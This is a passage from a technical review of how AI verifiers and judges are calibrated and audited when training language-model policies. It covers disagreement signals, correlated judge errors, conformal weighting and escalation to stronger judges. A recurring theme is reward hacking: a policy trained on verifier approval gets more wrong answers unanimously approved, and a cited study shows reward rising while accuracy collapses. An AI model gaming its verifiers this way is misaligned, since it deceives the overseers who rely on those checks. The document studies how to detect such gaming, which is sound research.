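where s is the logistic function and the audit determines a, b and c. With the invented values a = −3, b = 7 and c = 2, the five that agree get a confidence of 93 per cent and the divided five get 86 per cent. If the fitted c is close to zero, the spread contains no information about correctness beyond what the mean already gives.

Now suppose the developer trains the policy to win these verifiers' approval and then audits another 1,000 answers.

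| Approvals | Answers, first audit | Share right | Answers, second audit | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 96% | 700 | 84% |
| 4 | 200 | 80% | 140 | 70% |
| 3 | 120 | 55% | 60 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 30% | 40 | 30% |
| 1 | 80 | 15% | 30 | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 4% | 30 | 3% |

The policy's overall accuracy has risen from 66 to 73 per cent, but the old map would have predicted 83 per cent. The system now accepts 112 wrong answers instead of 16. A developer who watched only the spread would have seen its average fall from 0.22 to 0.12, which looks like growing certainty.

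Refitting the map makes the confidence accurate again but nearly useless. No group reaches 95 per cent now, so 940 of the 1,000 answers need a reviewer. To separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones among the 700 unanimous approvals, the developer needs information that isn't in the votes, such as a verdict from a verifier that wasn't used in training.

A developer can detect the change with few labels by concentrating on unanimous approvals. An alarm set to go off at ten or more errors in 100 unanimous approvals would go off less than 1 per cent of the time at the old error rate and about 97 per cent of the time at the new one. The danger is realistic, because when Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy on the approval of four evaluators, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed.

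### How much agreement reveals

The mapping step works on fixed benchmarks. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested it with five agents that answered questions themselves instead of verifying other answers. All five were the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different role, such as devil's advocate, and they answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks. Using the vote share as confidence, so that four votes out of five means 80 per cent, gave an average calibration error of 0.084. A logistic regression on the vote and on features of the disagreement, such as the strength of the minority's argument, reduced the error to 0.036.

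Most of this improvement probably came from fitting to labelled answers, which plain vote counting does not use. Another version used the geometry of the agents' written reasoning. It was barely better than the vote count at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its calibration error was 0.040.

The richer features did help the system decide when to abstain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it could answer 66 per cent of the questions with 95 per cent accuracy, while vote counting could answer only 40 per cent at the same accuracy. The features also ranked answers equally well on a benchmark that the regression had not seen. But the agents had not been trained to win votes, so these results are weak evidence about whether the regression would stay reliable under optimisation.

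Jiang found disagreement more informative when it came from different models. Replacing two of the Qwen agents with a smaller Llama model made disagreement less frequent, but the vote count's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

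Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, get by with one extra model and no extra writing. The second model reads the first one's answer, and its surprise is

surprise = exp(−average log probability that it gives each token of the answer).

If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 50 per cent, the answer has a surprise of 2. If the probability is 1 per cent, the surprise is 100. A model's uncertainty about its own answer can't reveal a confident error, but that answer may have a high surprise under a second model.

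On MMLU, this surprise signal had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of similar size from a different family did as well as a stronger one. On school mathematics, the signal reached only 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing final answers reached 0.90, but took much more computation.

The method fails when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. When a Qwen model checked a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same answers.

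### Judges that repeat one another's mistakes

Judges often share gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures these by how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, so that shared success on easy questions doesn't count. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured something similar on rubrics, using 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from benchmarks with human judgments. They compared three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two cheap classifiers that output probabilities instead of text.

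The language models repeated most of the classifiers' confident errors, even though the classifiers work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took each classifier's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as one classifier, Jev, in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent. Independent errors would have produced about 50 per cent, after allowing for each judge's general tendency to give that answer. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 per cent of Jev's confident errors.

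Some of these mistakes may not be real errors. On the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On a set of learners' essays, they put 36 per cent of their grades in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4 per cent there. The cause matters little, though, to a developer who wants to predict human ratings. Judges can agree with each other and still all grade more harshly than people do, and the developer can detect this only by comparing their grades with human labels.

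Taking the median verdict of a panel of these judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to set the width of reward intervals, bases its guarantee on a ranking argument that assumes nothing about how the verifier works. Suppose we measure how wrong each of 99 labelled verdicts was. If the next verdict comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking from least to most wrong, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being among the worst five. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability.

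Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, use this idea to weight the criteria in a rubric. One model judges each criterion six times, under six prompts that ask the same thing in different words, and the majority decides. Let d be the distance between the share of passes and the majority verdict. It is 0 for a unanimous verdict and 1/6 for a vote of five to one. The verdict's weight is

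(1 + number of labelled cases at least d from the truth) / (1 + number of labelled cases),

where a labelled case's distance from the truth is the gap between its share of passes and its correct label. If 150 of 999 labelled cases were at least 1/6 from the truth, a five-to-one verdict would get a weight of 0.15 and a unanimous one a weight of 1.

With about 2,000 labelled criteria, this method predicted human preferences better than equal weights in all 15 combinations of three judge models and five benchmarks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 69.8 per cent on questions about research and from 78.0 to 80.2 per cent on a general rubric benchmark. The votes and the weights both contributed. On the research questions, six votes with equal weights reached 64.5 per cent, and the weights with single votes reached 64.8 per cent.

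The weights also improved policy training. After 150 steps, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 76.5 per cent of comparisons on the chat test Arena-Hard, compared with 61.9 per cent for a policy trained with equal weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, it scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for the equal-weights policy. The science result is stronger evidence because a policy can't raise that score by matching a judge's preferences.

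The guarantee is that a verdict has at most a 5 per cent chance of being correct and getting a weight of 0.05 or less, and likewise for any other level. This protects correct verdicts from an undeserved discount but doesn't limit how often a heavily weighted verdict is wrong. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of exactly 1, because its d is 0 and every labelled case is at least 0 from the truth. This would be so even if half the unanimous verdicts in the labelled sample had been wrong. The method therefore reduces the influence of verdicts that depend on wording, but the developer still needs an audit table to learn how far to trust the unanimous ones.

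Policy training also undermines exchangeability, because it favours the answers that the verifiers approve. In the first invented audit, 20 of the 1,000 verdicts (16 approvals and four rejections) were unanimous and wrong. By the ranking argument, the next verdict has at most a 21 in 1,001 chance, or 2.1 per cent, of being as bad. That limit is correct for the old policy's answers but doesn't apply to the new policy's answers in the second audit, where 11.3 per cent of the verdicts were unanimous and wrong.

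A developer could try to reweight the old labels by how much more probable training has made each answer, which can be computed, but the weights soon concentrate on a few answers. As a rule of thumb, n reweighted labels are worth about n/(1 + χ²) fresh ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old. In the earlier example with three answers, χ² was 40.8 at β = 0.5, so 1,000 old labels would be worth about 24 fresh ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that policy training can strain their assumption and suggest recalibrating from time to time, but they did not test this.

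### Spending more effort where the verifier is unsure

A calibrated verifier can decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p).

For C = 99 per cent, the search needs 7 attempts when p is 50 per cent and 44 when p is 10 per cent. If the verifier estimates p at 50 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent, the search stops after 7 attempts, which have only a 52 per cent chance of including a correct solution.

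Park and colleagues found overestimates like this in a leading open process reward model with 7 billion parameters. They had six language models finish partial solutions several times and compared the reward model's score with the share of attempts that succeeded. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. They then retrained only the output layer to predict quantiles of the success rate, using 500 problems from an easier dataset. The errors on AIME fell to between 0.004 and 0.10. The lowest error was for a small model that solved 0.4 per cent of the problems, so a constant forecast near zero would have done as well.

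They used the 10 per cent quantile as a cautious estimate of p when choosing the number of attempts. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one of the stronger models reached 85.7 per cent accuracy with under a third of the usual 64 attempts, compared with 86.4 per cent using all 64. The original scores were so optimistic that the system almost always stopped after one attempt, which gave an accuracy of 75.7 per cent.

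Because the success rate depends on the model that continues the solution, this kind of map becomes outdated when the policy changes, even if the policy has not learned to exploit the verifier. The map's predictions will be too low if the policy gets better at finishing solutions, and too high if it learns to write convincing but unproductive steps. The developer needs an audit in either case and can't assume in advance which way the error will go.

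Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, found that process reward models give unreliable scores to reasoning unlike their training data. The paper's search method estimates the uncertainty in these scores by Monte Carlo dropout and uses it to decide where to spend computation.

An ensemble can also keep a search from discarding good solutions too early. In a step-by-step search, a language model writes several possible next steps, a value model estimates each partial solution's chance of success, and the search continues only those with the highest estimates. If the value model underrates a correct path, the search loses it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, gave the value model ten output components with fixed random parts, much like random prior functions. They used Thompson sampling to choose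 which paths to keep, so a path with an uncertain value had a chance of surviving.

They measured coverage, the share of school mathematics problems for which at least one of the final solutions was correct.

| Solutions sampled | No search | Ordinary search | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

When the search produced only one solution, exploring wasted that attempt on doubtful paths. With 16 solutions, exploring recovered nearly all of what ordinary search had lost, but did no better than sampling without search. Coverage doesn't measure whether the verifier can pick out the correct solution afterwards. Yu and colleagues report that uncertainty didn't help on a harder dataset, where the value model was too poor, and that a value can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

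Other verifiers learn to use agreement among the policy's own answers. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained one that reads all the sampled solutions together, then estimates the chance that each is correct. Stopping sampling once one estimate passed a threshold matched the accuracy of earlier verifiers in less than half the time. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier to rate two solutions from 0 to 10 and to request more only if it judges both wrong. It can catch two solutions with the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would accept.

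### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

If the verifier can't identify a correct answer, more attempts by the same policy don't help, and a different judge may work better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired an 8-billion-parameter preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging. The preference model takes two answers together as input and estimates its uncertainty with a formula close to the Bayesian linear head's. The estimate captures only epistemic uncertainty, because a stronger judge can't resolve differences in taste.

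On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can spot subtle errors despite attractive style, the preference model alone was right on 68.0 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1 per cent. Sending the most uncertain 44 per cent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty achieved 69 per cent of the gain from sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1, with 44 per cent of the calls.

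The effect on policy training is less clear. When DeepSeek-R1 judged about 18 per cent of the pairs during training, the policy scored 29.8 per cent on Arena-Hard if those pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and 28.5 per cent if they were chosen at random. With no pairs judged by DeepSeek-R1, it scored 28.1 per cent. But when DeepSeek-R1 judged fewer pairs, also chosen at random, the policy scored only 26.5 per cent. Occasional help from a better judge is unlikely to make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

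Rao and Callison-Burch got a more discouraging result with their cheap classifiers. They used a classifier's verdict when it was confident and passed the other cases to a language model. Even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the fallback was one of the three original language models. It did, however, match the best language-model judge for less than half the price on most of the datasets.

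The two studies are consistent once we account for what the system is compared with. A system that passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge can surpass that judge only on the cases it keeps, where the weaker verifier is right and the stronger judge would have been wrong. Correlated errors make such cases rare. Xu and colleagues' system didn't surpass DeepSeek-R1 overall either, but DeepSeek-R1 was so much better than the preference model that calling it on well-chosen cases was worthwhile. Passing on uncertain cases is thus mainly a way to get most of a strong judge's accuracy with fewer calls to it, and it doesn't catch confident errors that both judges share.

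### Testing the whole procedure

Researchers have tested every step of the procedure, but in separate studies.

| | Several verdicts per answer | Fitted to labels | What the confidence decided | Policy trained | Audit during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Five agents, one model | Yes | When to abstain | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Six prompts, one model | Yes | Weight of each criterion | Yes | No |
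| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Number of attempts | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | When to ask a stronger judge | Yes | No |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | No | Yes | Size of the reward | Yes | Yes |

Pan and colleagues come closest to the full procedure, but their six verdicts come from one model, and they didn't check whether the weights stayed appropriate as the policy learned. Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked calibration throughout training and found that it remained good, but their run was short and they used a single judge, so there was no spread to examine.

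An experiment could combine the steps on mathematics or programming problems, where a program can check every answer and the results can be kept out of training. Five verifiers from different model families would judge the answers, and a sixth would be excluded from the reward. Researchers would train one group of policies on the verifiers' mean verdict, another on a confidence map fitted once at the start, and a third on a map refitted at regular intervals. Each group would get the same total number of labels, so the third would have fewer for its first map, which would be rougher. Training would have to continue until the first group's accuracy began to fall, because a shorter run might not test the maps.

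The most informative figure would be the share of unanimous approvals that are right, tracked over time. If it stays constant, one audit is enough. If it falls but refitting keeps the confidence accurate, developers should budget for repeated audits and expect to pass on more cases as training proceeds. If the sixth verifier rejects many of the wrong answers that the other five have come to approve, holding a verifier back from training is a cheap alternative that preserves useful disagreement. If it approves them too, the verifiers share the remaining errors, and developers will need outside labels to find them.
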